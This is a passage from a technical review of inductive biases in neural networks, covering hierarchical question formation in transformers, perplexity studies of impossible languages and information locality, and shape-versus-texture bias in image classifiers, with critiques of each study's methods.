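When Ahuja and colleagues removed the copying examples, the language models' score on English questions dropped sharply, but their score on tense hardly changed. The researchers suggest this is because the training pairs for tense already contain the sentence structures used in the tense test, whereas the training data for questions, without the copying examples, has no relative clauses on the subject, which the question test uses.

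This also weakens part of the comparison between objectives. The classification networks output a single label, so they had no copying examples. They may have failed on English questions because they never saw the relevant kind of sentence, rather than because of their objective.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) investigated which copying examples matter. They distinguished centre-embedded sentences, in which a relative clause interrupts the main clause ("My walrus who doesn't sing does move"), from right-branching sentences, in which the relative clause comes at the end ("My walrus does move the dogs that do wait"). They made three training sets, each containing all the question examples. One set had no copying examples, one had only right-branching ones and one had only centre-embedded ones. They trained 50 language models on each set, differing only in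 random seed.

Every model was perfect on familiar kinds of question. When the training data had no centre-embedded sentences, none of the 50 seeds led to the hierarchical rule, even though the models were trained on language modelling for as long as before. When all the copying examples were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. So the language-modelling objective is not enough to produce a hierarchical preference without suitable sentences to predict.

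Qin and colleagues explain the difference by what a model needs to predict the next word. In a right-branching sentence, each verb is close to its subject, so pairs of neighbouring words are nearly enough. In a centre-embedded sentence, the relative clause can be any length, and the model has to keep track of the main subject while processing another verb. Representing the sentence as a tree is then more efficient than storing many word sequences.

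Their results on tense support this. Centre-embedded sentences can appear in the tense examples themselves and still fit both rules, as long as the subject and the distracting noun are both singular or both plural. The researchers left out the copying task and varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95%. At 5%, most models did worse than chance on right-branching test sentences and about as well as chance on centre-embedded ones. When the share reached 50%, most models got both kinds right.

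### Runs that disagree

The scores varied between seeds, and in some runs they also changed greatly from one point in training to the next. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by testing each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the changes:

TV = (1/T) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

where Accₜ is the score at checkpoint t and T is the number of checkpoints. A model that alternates between 20% and 80% has a TV of 0.6. One that switches once from 0% to 100% during 150 checkpoints has a TV of less than 0.01.

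Researchers trained models from 50 random seeds on each of five mixtures of centre-embedded and right-branching copying examples. In every mixture, the stable runs ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy. The mixture affected how often each outcome occurred and how many runs were unstable. When 10% of the copying examples were right-branching, some stable runs settled on the hierarchical rule and others on the linear one, even though the architecture, objective and data were the same.

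An exception to this pattern appeared when the researchers varied the number of distinct syntax trees among the centre-embedded copying examples. With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With between 5 and 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the models reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. A middling score can therefore come from a model that changes its answers during training or from one that has learned a rule for only some structures.

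Experiments that looked inside these networks suggest why a model might switch between rules during training. Ahuja and colleagues took a language model after 15,000 training steps, when it chose the main auxiliary in 30% of test questions, and searched for attention heads to switch off without changing any weights. Switching off one set of heads raised the score to 100%, and switching off another lowered it to 0% while accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect. From early in training, the network contained parts that could carry out each rule, and both usually remained until the end.

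The search used 100 of the test sentences, so it could in principle have created the rules instead of finding them. As a control, Ahuja and colleagues ran it on untrained networks and report that it never did better than the 25% expected from guessing. They also added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, then found no set of heads that followed the linear rule, even after trying 128 search settings. The account is still incomplete, because in networks with one attention head per layer, the search found neither rule on average, although these networks scored about 70%.

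Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 seeds per setting and for twice as long, which showed the distribution of scores more clearly. With six layers and 90% centre-embedded copying examples, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. With three layers, the scores had a single peak around 70%, and few runs reached 100%. An average in the seventies would describe a typical three-layer run fairly well, but it might not match any of the six-layer runs.

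The two peaks also appeared when the researchers measured the probability the models assigned to the correct answers, so they did not come from scoring each answer as right or wrong. The linear outcome persisted even when all the copying examples were centre-embedded, perhaps because the sentences were not varied enough.

These results affect how far we can trust a comparison based on five seeds. Suppose three-quarters of runs end at 100% and the rest at 0%. The average of five runs would be 100% in about 24% of experiments, and 60% or lower in about 37%. The gap between the 76% for language models on English questions and the 60% for 12-layer prefix models could therefore easily be due to chance. The evidence against the other objectives is stronger, because none of their runs on English questions was perfect in any setting the researchers tried.

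### When is a hierarchical grammar simpler?

A language model has to predict whole sentences, and a hierarchical description of all of them may be shorter than a linear one, even though moving the first auxiliary seems simpler than finding the one that belongs to the main clause. Ahuja and colleagues tested this idea with a method that Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier had used in 2011 to study how children might learn grammar.

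The method compares grammars, here sets of rewriting rules with probabilities, that could have produced the training sentences. The researchers used the agreement task and replaced words with categories such as "singular noun", so that many sentences shared one type. They wrote a hierarchical grammar, which builds sentences from phrases and makes each verb agree with its subject. They also wrote a linear one, which builds sentences from left to right and makes each verb agree with the nearest noun. The training data contained only the sentence types that both could produce. Bayes' rule then gives each grammar G a score for the data D:

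p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) × p(G)

The likelihood p(D | G) is high if the grammar makes the observed sentence types probable. The prior p(G) is high if the grammar has few symbols and rules. With the researchers' usual setting, each additional phrase symbol halves one factor of the prior. For the larger dataset, the hierarchical grammar needed 25 phrase symbols and the linear grammar needed 41, so this factor alone favoured the hierarchical grammar by about 65,000 (2¹⁶) to 1.

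The researchers also included a flat grammar, which lists every sentence type separately, and a one-state grammar, which lets any category follow any other. The table gives log probabilities, so numbers closer to zero are better. Each total is the sum of the log prior and the log likelihood.

| Grammar | 120 types: prior | 120 types: likelihood | 120 types: total | 12 types: prior | 12 types: likelihood | 12 types: total |
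|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |
| Flat | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |

With 120 sentence types, the linear grammar fits the data slightly better than the hierarchical one, but the penalty for its greater length far outweighs that advantage. The hierarchical grammar has the best combined score for fit and length, and transformers trained on these data got close to 100% of the main verbs right.

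With 12 types, the one-state grammar has the best total. Ahuja and colleagues describe this in their introduction as a case where regular grammars (which work from left to right) beat hierarchical ones. That is correct because the one-state grammar is regular, but this grammar doesn't contain the linear agreement rule. The grammar that does contain the rule loses to the hierarchical grammar on both datasets. The transformers trained on the smaller dataset showed no preference for either rule and got about 50% of the main verbs right.

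This outcome makes sense if the one-state grammar is the right comparison, because that grammar has no agreement rule. Comparing only the hierarchical and linear grammars would have led to the wrong prediction, a hierarchical preference on the smaller dataset. As with the counting rule, the conclusion depends on which candidates the evaluator includes. The details of the prior mattered little, since the ranking stayed the same for all 49 combinations of settings the researchers tried.

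Ahuja and colleagues claim only a correlation between the best grammar and the transformers' behaviour, based on two datasets. Only the larger dataset has relative clauses, so the two differ in more than their number of sentence types. One would expect the same result from Qin and colleagues' findings on centre embedding and variety, without any calculation about grammars. The two explanations are compatible, since centre-embedded sentences may be what makes a linear grammar long. But the experiment can't show that the transformers learned a rule because it was simpler.

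### From artificial sentences to child-sized text

The networks in these experiments learned from artificial sentences with a tiny vocabulary. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on more natural text. They used sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, to cover estimates of how much language a child hears by the age of five, and added a set of 100 million words. They also made versions of the three smaller sets without the sentences that directly show the correct rule, so that models trained on them had to generalise from indirect evidence.

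The researchers tested four kinds of grammatical knowledge:

- Question formation: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is grammatical, and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is not.
- Islands, parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from: "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is ungrammatical.
- Binding, which governs words such as "herself": in "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word can't be "himself".
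- Contraction of "want to": "When do you wanna laugh?" is grammatical, and "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

Each test consists of pairs of sentences, and a model is correct when it scores the grammatical sentence as more predictable. Chance is 50%. The table shows the transformers' accuracy averaged over three seeds, with the original GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, for comparison.

| Test | 10 million words, no direct evidence | 50 million words, no direct evidence | 100 million words, nothing removed | GPT-2 |
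|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 43.6% |

Yang and colleagues take the above-chance results at 10 million words as evidence that transformers can learn hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence. This is hard to accept for question formation, because the scores did not improve with more text, and a model that predicts each word from only the previous four scored 60.7% with the same 10 million words, higher than the transformer. That model can't have used a general rule about main clauses to choose the right sentence.

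These low scores don't contradict the 76% that Ahuja and colleagues found, because the task is different. Their networks were trained to turn statements into questions and then had to produce new ones. The newer test only compares the probabilities a model assigns to two finished questions, without giving the model the statement that either came from.

Direct evidence made little difference. Transformers trained on 10 million words got 55.0% of the question pairs right when the text included such evidence and 55.7% when it didn't. The type of text seems to have mattered more. In Yang and colleagues' table of accuracies, transformers trained on Wikipedia scored higher on questions than those trained on child-oriented text at every training size, with 61.0% at 10 million words and 60.4% at 100 million, although they report that child-oriented text worked better for question formation.

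Finally, using the 10-million-word set, the researchers tried to improve the transformers by adding three biases. Some models acquired a bias from brief training on nested brackets before any English. For others, the researchers used a parser to find each sentence's syntactic structure and trained the models' attention to follow it. The third bias imitated a young child's limited memory by making attention favour recent words at first, then gradually removing the restriction.

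Attention guided by syntax helped most with question formation and binding. Like the tree-structured networks of 2020, these models learned from sentence structure that someone else had supplied. Syntax-guided attention did not help with islands, but combining bracket training with the memory limit did. On three broader grammar tests, syntax-guided attention gave the best results and the memory limit the next best, but on the four poverty-of-the-stimulus tests the differences were smaller and less consistent. Yang and colleagues tried only one version of each bias, with fixed settings, and acknowledge that other versions might produce a different pattern.

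## Ease of learning: natural, altered and impossible languages

In the question-formation experiments, researchers gave a network data that fit two rules and checked which rule it followed. Another way to look for a bias is to train copies of the same untrained network on different languages, some natural and some altered, and compare how easily they learn. If the network learns English faster than a scrambled version of English, or predicts it better after training, that suggests its built-in bias suits English.

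Much of this work responds to a claim that Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull made in the *New York Times* in 2023, that large language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Linguists call a language impossible if people could not acquire it in the normal way, for example because its grammar depends on counting words. If the claim is right, a model's success with English reveals little about how people learn it, because the model would have succeeded with almost any language.

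Researchers usually measure learning by perplexity:

PP = exp[−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)]

Here w₁ to w_N are the tokens of a test text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and lower perplexity is better.

### Twelve altered versions of English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, altered a collection of about 100 million words of English in twelve ways, which fall into three families:

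- Shuffles reorder the tokens of each sentence. One version picks a new random order every time. Three use a fixed order for each sentence length, three reorder tokens within windows of 3, 5 or 10, and one puts all the even-numbered tokens before the odd-numbered ones.
- Reversals turn round the whole sentence, or only the part after a marker that the researchers inserted at a random point.
- Hops strip the ending from present-tense verbs and mark singular or plural with a separate symbol. The English-like version is "They clean P his very messy bookshelf", and the altered versions move the symbol four tokens or four words further on.

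Each family's control was English with the same markers and the same selection of sentences. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, on each language with five random seeds.

The controls had the lowest perplexity in all three families. Random shuffles were hardest, followed by fixed shuffles and then shuffles within windows, which became easier as the window shrank. Reversals were much closer to their control, and the hop languages differed very little from theirs.

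Perplexity averages over all tokens, while a hop changes the position of only one, so Kallini and colleagues also measured the surprisal of the marker, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Surprisal was lowest when the marker directly followed the verb and highest when the model had to count four words. But the models still learned the counting rules. The researchers swapped internal activity between sentences with singular and plural subjects and found that all three kinds of model carried the subject's number forward in the same way, though the control model learned to do so earlier.

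### Other languages, mixed results

Two groups repeated the experiment in more languages with the same architecture. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one that tested child-sized text, used translations of the same sentences into 12 languages, so that every model learned from the same content. It compared each language with nine shuffled or reversed versions. The natural version had the lowest average perplexity throughout training in every language but Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly, but not significantly, lower perplexity. In some languages, including French and Portuguese, the natural version's advantage shrank or lost significance later in training.

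Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained models on Wikipedia text in nine languages and six altered versions of each. The natural language had the lower average perplexity in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). They conclude that GPT-2 doesn't systematically distinguish possible from impossible languages.

Within that total, the results varied by alteration. The natural version won in 8 of 9 languages against a version that swapped neighbouring words, but in only 2 of 9 against full reversal and 2 of 9 against a version that swapped the first and third words. It won 16 of 27 comparisons with the other three alterations. The total also doesn't show how large the wins were, and many of the learning curves nearly coincided. The reported computing time was about 81 hours, at roughly an hour per run. That is enough for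 only one run on each of the 81 datasets, so some of the narrow wins may be due to the random seed.

Results conflict on whether fully reversed text is harder to learn than natural text. It was harder in at least 11 of the 12 languages Yang and colleagues tested, but no harder in 7 of the 9 tested by Ziv and colleagues. The groups used different texts, and only Yang and colleagues gradually increased the step size at the start of training. Ziv and colleagues argue that a method for explaining human languages shouldn't give opposite results when such settings change. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain which languages exist. It is less surprising that findings about a network's inductive bias depend on the training procedure, because the optimiser is one source of that bias.

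The studies also used different tokenisers, which divide text into tokens. In Kallini and colleagues' example, GPT-2's tokeniser splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf". Shuffling tokens can scatter these pieces across the sentence and destroy some of the easiest predictions. Ziv and colleagues used whole words as tokens, so their shuffles couldn't break words apart and may have been milder. This difference doesn't explain the conflict over full reversal, which keeps the pieces of a word together.

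Comparisons between languages are harder still. Yang and colleagues found that natural Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled in windows of three. A classifier that used perplexity to separate natural from impossible languages scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Ziv and colleagues likewise found that each language clustered with its own altered versions. But perplexity is an average per token, so two models that give a sentence the same probability will have different perplexities if one splits it into four tokens and the other into eight. Yang and colleagues found no significant correlation between tokens per word and perplexity, but the correlation was 0.56 with only 11 languages (p = 0.076), so the result is weak evidence that tokenisation had no effect.

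### Unequal entropy

Even with identical tokens, two languages can have different perplexities for a learner that knows both perfectly. On average, log perplexity has two parts:

ln PP = H + D

H is the language's entropy per token, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the exact probabilities. Only D reflects how well the model has learned, because it measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. For an ideal learner, D is zero.

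Suppose a language has 4,096 equally likely sentences of four different words, and no two sentences use the same set of words. Identifying a sentence takes 12 bits, or 3 bits per word, so an ideal learner has a perplexity of 2³ = 8. If the words of each sentence are then put in a random order, the 24 possible orders add log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. The total rises to about 16.6 bits, or 4.15 per word, and the ideal learner's perplexity rises to 17.7. A researcher who compared only the perplexities might conclude that the learner had a bias against free word order.

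If the researcher instead applies one fixed reordering to every sentence, there are still 4,096 equally likely sentences, so the ideal perplexity remains 8. The extra perplexity of fixed shuffles and reversals therefore comes from the network, while at least part of the extra perplexity of random shuffles comes from the language.

An alteration can also lower entropy. Yang and colleagues rearranged the determiner, number, adjective and noun in each noun phrase into one of five fixed orders, in four languages. Two of these orders, including the one in "books three the fantastically interesting", are unknown in human languages. All five versions had lower average perplexity than natural text, although the differences were not significant in three of the four languages. Yang and colleagues suggest that the fixed orders removed exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". In the four-word language,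 if one sentence in ten used a second order, the ideal perplexity would be about 8.7, and removing the exceptions would bring it back to 8. Such a drop can therefore be explained without a bias towards the altered language.

Entropy also matters for interpreting results from larger models. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on altered English and compared them with GPT-2. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered version than on its control.

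| Alteration | GPT-2 | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 3 billion | Qwen, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 22.4% | 17.0% |
| Marker four words after verb | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Part of sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

The larger models had smaller gaps for every alteration except the random shuffle. Jia and colleagues attribute this exception to the loss of meaning when words are shuffled. Entropy is a simpler explanation, since no model, however large, can learn to predict a random order.

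The researchers conclude that scale lets models master impossible languages by relying on meaning instead of grammar. But the larger models had already been extensively pretrained, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of biases acquired in pretraining. The two models with 3 billion parameters have very different gaps, so parameter count can't be the whole explanation. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train small and large networks from scratch on the same altered text.

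### Information locality

A fixed shuffle keeps the entropy of a language but moves related words apart. Kallini and colleagues suggest that this separation makes the shuffled language hard for GPT-2 to learn, because GPT-2 has a bias towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together.

Two languages can have the same entropy but differ in local predictability. Suppose the sentences of one language have the form xxyy, where x and y are each a or b at random, so the possible sentences are aaaa, aabb, bbaa and bbbb. Swapping the two middle letters gives a second language of the form xyxy, with the sentences aaaa, abab, baba and bbbb. Both languages have four equally likely sentences and an ideal perplexity of about 1.41. A learner that knows its position in the sentence but can see only the previous letter still reaches 1.41 in the first language,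 because it can predict the second and fourth letters with certainty. In the second language, the previous letter never helps, so a and b are equally likely at every position and the learner's perplexity is 2.

Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, measured information locality using m-local entropy, the uncertainty about the next symbol given only the m − 1 symbols before it. Transformers and LSTMs both had more difficulty with languages that had higher m-local entropy, in altered natural text as well as in artificial languages.

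McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, built languages in which nearby symbols carry no information at all. They call a language k-antilocal if

I(W; Cₙ) = 0 for all n ≤ k

where W is a symbol, Cₙ is a stretch of n symbols next to it, and I is the information that one gives about the other. To make such a language, they generated k + 1 independent streams of symbols and interleaved them, taking one symbol from each stream in turn. The symbols that help to predict the next one are then at least k + 1 positions back. In the control language, the same streams followed one another, so its entropy was identical.

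GPT-2 reached a final loss within 1% of the theoretical minimum on every language, for values of k from 1 to 8. But it learned the interleaved languages more slowly than their controls, and the delay generally grew with k. If the researchers had stopped training early, they would have recorded the delay as a difference in final performance. They report that in 2026 Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with unusual word orders, which models learned more slowly but eventually predicted about as well.

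It isn't obvious why a transformer should have this bias, since attention gives it access to all earlier positions at once. McInnerney and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training objective of predicting text from left to right. DeBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, learned the interleaved languages as easily as the controls. If they are right, locality is a built-in bias of GPT-2's training, not of transformers in general. But DeBERTa also represents position differently from GPT-2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

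Locality could explain the hop results too. Tim Hunter states his objection in the title of his 2025 paper, *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. A constituent is a group of words that forms a unit in the sentence's structure, such as "his very messy bookshelf". In the hop control, the marker comes directly after the verb, which a network can learn without representing constituents. The experiment therefore compares a distance of zero between verb and marker with a distance of four. A test of constituent structure would need to compare a language whose marker comes at the end of a phrase, such as the verb's object, with a counting language whose marker is equally far from the verb on average.

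### The dispute over human-like biases

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who worked with Kallini on the 2024 study, use these results to argue more broadly that linguists can learn from language models. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, they argue that networks have biases that suit language, including information locality and the preference for functions of low sensitivity. Such biases may help with many tasks besides language. They see this as evidence against the idea that learning a language requires strict constraints specific to grammar, but not against inborn biases in general.

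Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that language models learn some impossible languages easily, and that this is enough to refute them as models of human learning. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that any learner that does well on one kind of data must do badly on others. If so, evidence of a human-like bias has to come from which languages are harder than English for GPT-2, not from the fact that some are.

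Bowers and Mitchell say the 2024 study found that two impossible languages were harder to learn than English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that all the altered languages were harder. They are right about that study, but some of its differences were very small, and Ziv and colleagues' experiments did not reproduce the reversal result. The evidence for a locality bias is better than the evidence that impossible languages are generally harder for GPT-2 to learn.

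Futrell and Mahowald also argue that a model can be informative even if it learns impossible languages. They cite a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Ziv and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that people use different brain regions for possible and impossible languages. If both descriptions are correct, a learner can treat two languages differently without finding either one harder, so equal ease of learning can't show that a network lacks a human bias.

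### Learning quickly and preferring a rule

Each of these altered languages is an unambiguous training set. A network trained on reversed English, for example, gets only reversed English, so its data don't fit two orders equally well. How quickly a network learns each order may not show which one it would learn from data that fit both.

Suppose a learner gives rule A a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰ and rule B a prior of 2⁻²⁰, and each example rules out half of the remaining alternatives to the true rule. The learner needs about 10 examples to reach even odds on A if A is true, and about 20 for B if B is true. That difference would be unnoticeable in a training set of millions of sentences. But if the data fit both rules, the learner favours A by 1,024 to 1, and more data that fit both won't change those odds.

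Conversely, a network may learn one language slowly because gradient descent makes slow progress on it, even if it would have no preference between the two languages' rules when both fit the data. Ease and preference do sometimes go together. Marty and colleagues, for example, predicted which visual clue a network would rely on from how hard each one was to learn separately. But researchers have to test the connection in each case.

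Yang and colleagues found a discrepancy of this sort with their noun-phrase orders. Perplexity did not distinguish the known orders from the unknown ones, so they also tested the trained models on pairs of sentences, one in natural order and one in altered order. In all four languages, models trained on the two unknown orders chose the order from their training less consistently than models trained on natural text did. In English and Chinese, models trained on the three known orders were also less consistent, so the result in those languages is weaker evidence of a human-like bias.

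A more direct test uses training examples that don't determine the order of modifiers. English speakers put the adjective closest to the noun and the demonstrative ("this" or "those") furthest away, as in "two fluffy dogs" and "those two dogs". Most languages follow the same principle, including some that put modifiers after the noun. In a 2014 experiment by Culbertson and Adger, people learned an artificial language from examples with only one modifier per noun. When they first had to combine two, they tended to follow this principle.

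Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, gave transformers a similar problem. They took a 100-million-token sample of English Wikipedia and rewrote every noun phrase that combined these modifiers, so that "those two dogs" became "those dogs" in one sentence and "two dogs" in another. They then trained networks of three sizes, with five seeds each, and tested them on 150 items with two possible orders. The smallest networks gave the human-like order a higher probability in 76% of cases, the middle-sized ones in 73% and the largest in 70%.

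The networks' preference differed from the human one in its details. It was strongest for a demonstrative with a number, at 94% in the two smaller sizes, and weakest for a demonstrative with an adjective, where people's preference is usually strongest. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld also tested whether the networks were simply placing the modifier most strongly associated with a noun next to it. That rule predicted the networks' choices only 52% to 54% of the time, close to chance.

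Another possible explanation is that the networks put "those" first because they treated it as the same kind of word as "the", without representing how the modifiers combine in meaning. The researchers did not count "the" as a modifier, so phrases such as "the two dogs" and "the fluffy dogs" could stay in the training text. This explanation would not account for "two fluffy dogs", for which the networks' preference was weaker but still above chance.

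## Conflicting cues: shape and texture in image classifiers

A collection of ordinary photographs is close to an ambiguous training set. A cat usually has both the outline and the fur of a cat, so a network can learn to recognise cats by shape or by texture, the fine repeating pattern of a surface. To find out which cue a trained network follows, researchers show it an image in which the two disagree, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. This is the cue-conflict test. The label "cat" counts as a shape decision, "elephant" as a texture decision, and any other label as neither. Researchers usually summarise the results as a shape-bias score:

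shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

If a network gives 30 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 50 other answers, its shape bias is 30/50, or 60%, although half its answers followed neither cue. A network with 3 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 95 others would get the same score. Studies also summarize the score in different ways. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), for example, calculates it separately for each object category and reports the median.

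### The claim that convolutional networks prefer texture

For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 test images by style transfer, which uses a neural network to repaint one picture with the surface patterns of another. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 texture images, all from 16 categories such as cats, clocks and trucks. They used only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly. Ten people saw each combined image for a fraction of a second, then clicked on one of 16 category icons.

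People had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, had a shape bias of 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. When the researchers told another group of people to ignore shape and click on the texture, the group still showed a substantial shape bias.

A year earlier, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had reported that networks trained on ImageNet prefer shape, but it compared shape only with colour, as Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) point out in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. A network can prefer shape to colour but texture to shape, so the conclusion depended on which cues the evaluator considered, as it did when Wilson and Frank added the counting rule.

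### How much comes from the training images

Geirhos and colleagues thought that networks learned the texture bias from ImageNet rather than having it built in. Networks that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right label among their top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, so training on ImageNet does little to make a network learn whole shapes. The researchers repainted all the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%.

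Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, got a similar effect without paintings. They changed the data augmentation, the random alterations that engineers make to training images to add variety. The standard method crops each photograph to a random region, which may cover as little as 8% of it. Such a crop can cut off most of an object's outline but keep its texture. When the researchers cropped from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Larger random crops, altered colours, added blur and noise, and longer training together raised it to 62.2%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

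Changing the architecture had smaller effects. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%, compared with 20.2% for a version that replaced every convolution with attention. With the standard crops, four convolutional designs all favoured texture, with shape biases ranging from 11.2% to 28.2% for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Geirhos and colleagues had measured 42.9% for another trained copy of AlexNet. The two copies probably differed because they were trained differently.

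Hermann and colleagues also report shape and texture answers as shares of all answers, so readers can calculate what share followed neither cue. Because the last two networks in the table had their final layers retrained on ImageNet labels, they are comparable with each other but not exactly with the first two.

| ResNet-50 training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias |
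|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| Altered augmentation, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 38.4% | 62.2% |
| Image labels, final layers retrained | 13.5% | 48.2% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
| Guessing how far an image was rotated, final layers retrained | 14.2% | 29.8% | 56.0% | 32.3% |

The altered augmentation replaced texture answers with shape answers. Training on rotations also raised the shape bias, by about ten percentage points, but the network gave hardly any more shape answers; it mostly stopped recognising textures.

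In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on large letters made of small copies of a different letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The researchers conclude that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet, not from the inductive biases of convolutional networks. However, ease of learning doesn't establish preference, whether for images or languages. To test preference, researchers could train networks on large letters made of matching small ones, then test them on large letters made of different small ones.

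The augmentation results are better evidence that the training images matter. But if cropping makes shape a less reliable guide to the label than texture, the two cues no longer fit the training data equally well, and a network may rely on texture only because it predicts the label better.

### Learning a shape preference as toddlers do

At around the age of two, children begin to extend a new word to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture. In a 2002 study, Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds four invented names over seven weeks. Objects with the same name always had the same shape but differed in colour and material. The children then extended other new names by shape, while children without the lessons did not.

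In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) gave small networks similar training. In the simplest version, each object was a string of 60 bits, 20 each for shape, colour and texture, and only the shape bits determined the name. The researchers then presented an object with a new shape, colour and texture, along with three others that each matched it in one of those properties. They counted the network's choice as the one whose hidden-layer activity was most similar to that of the new object.

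Before training, a multilayer perceptron chose the shape match 35% of the time, close to the one in three expected from guessing. After three examples in each of four categories, it did so 80% of the time. A small convolutional network trained on pictures chose the shape match 75% of the time after six examples in each of eight categories. When names depended on colour instead, the convolutional network developed a colour preference after three examples in each of two categories.

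These biases are acquired, and the same architecture could acquire either one. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) likewise found that an agent's preference for shape or colour depended on the words it was trained on. The agent showed a notable shape bias only with a larger vocabulary of 20 shape words and no colour words.

Feinman and Lake also trained 20 networks on a mixture of shape, colour and texture names, in proportions based on children's early vocabularies. Networks whose shape choices increased most also learned the most object names, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.81 in a study of eight children. A network that learns faster in general would improve on both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that the shape preference speeds up word learning.

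### What happens when the background changes

Tartaglini and colleagues gave large networks a similar test. On each trial, the network processed a reference image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. The researchers recorded which of the last two produced internal activity more similar to that for the reference. Every trial counted as a shape or a texture decision, so no answers were excluded.

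The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in only 2% of trials with the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. Style transfer had spread the texture across the background as well as the object, so Tartaglini and colleagues gradually faded the background to white. As the background faded, every model chose shape more often. On a fully white background, ResNet-50 chose shape slightly more often than texture, while a vision transformer and a version of CLIP chose shape in 70% to 80% of trials.

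An untrained ResNet-50 also strongly preferred shape in this test, possibly because the reference and the shape match had identical outlines in the same position and so shared many pixels. The researchers therefore moved the objects to random positions, and the models still chose shape more often than chance. In a further test with unfamiliar shapes and textures in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 performed at about chance. CLIP and the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and vision transformer all chose shape more often than untrained networks of the same design, so training had increased their preference for shape.

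*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture from the test raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. Some of the increase in shape bias that Geirhos and colleagues obtained by training on such images may therefore come from networks learning to ignore the background.

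### Suppressing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three criticisms of the cue-conflict test. The transferred textures also carry colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may depend on more than texture. Texture fills the whole image while the shape occupies only part of it, which favours texture in a network that pools evidence from every position. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. The control with texture instructions used the same icons, so it doesn't rule out this effect.

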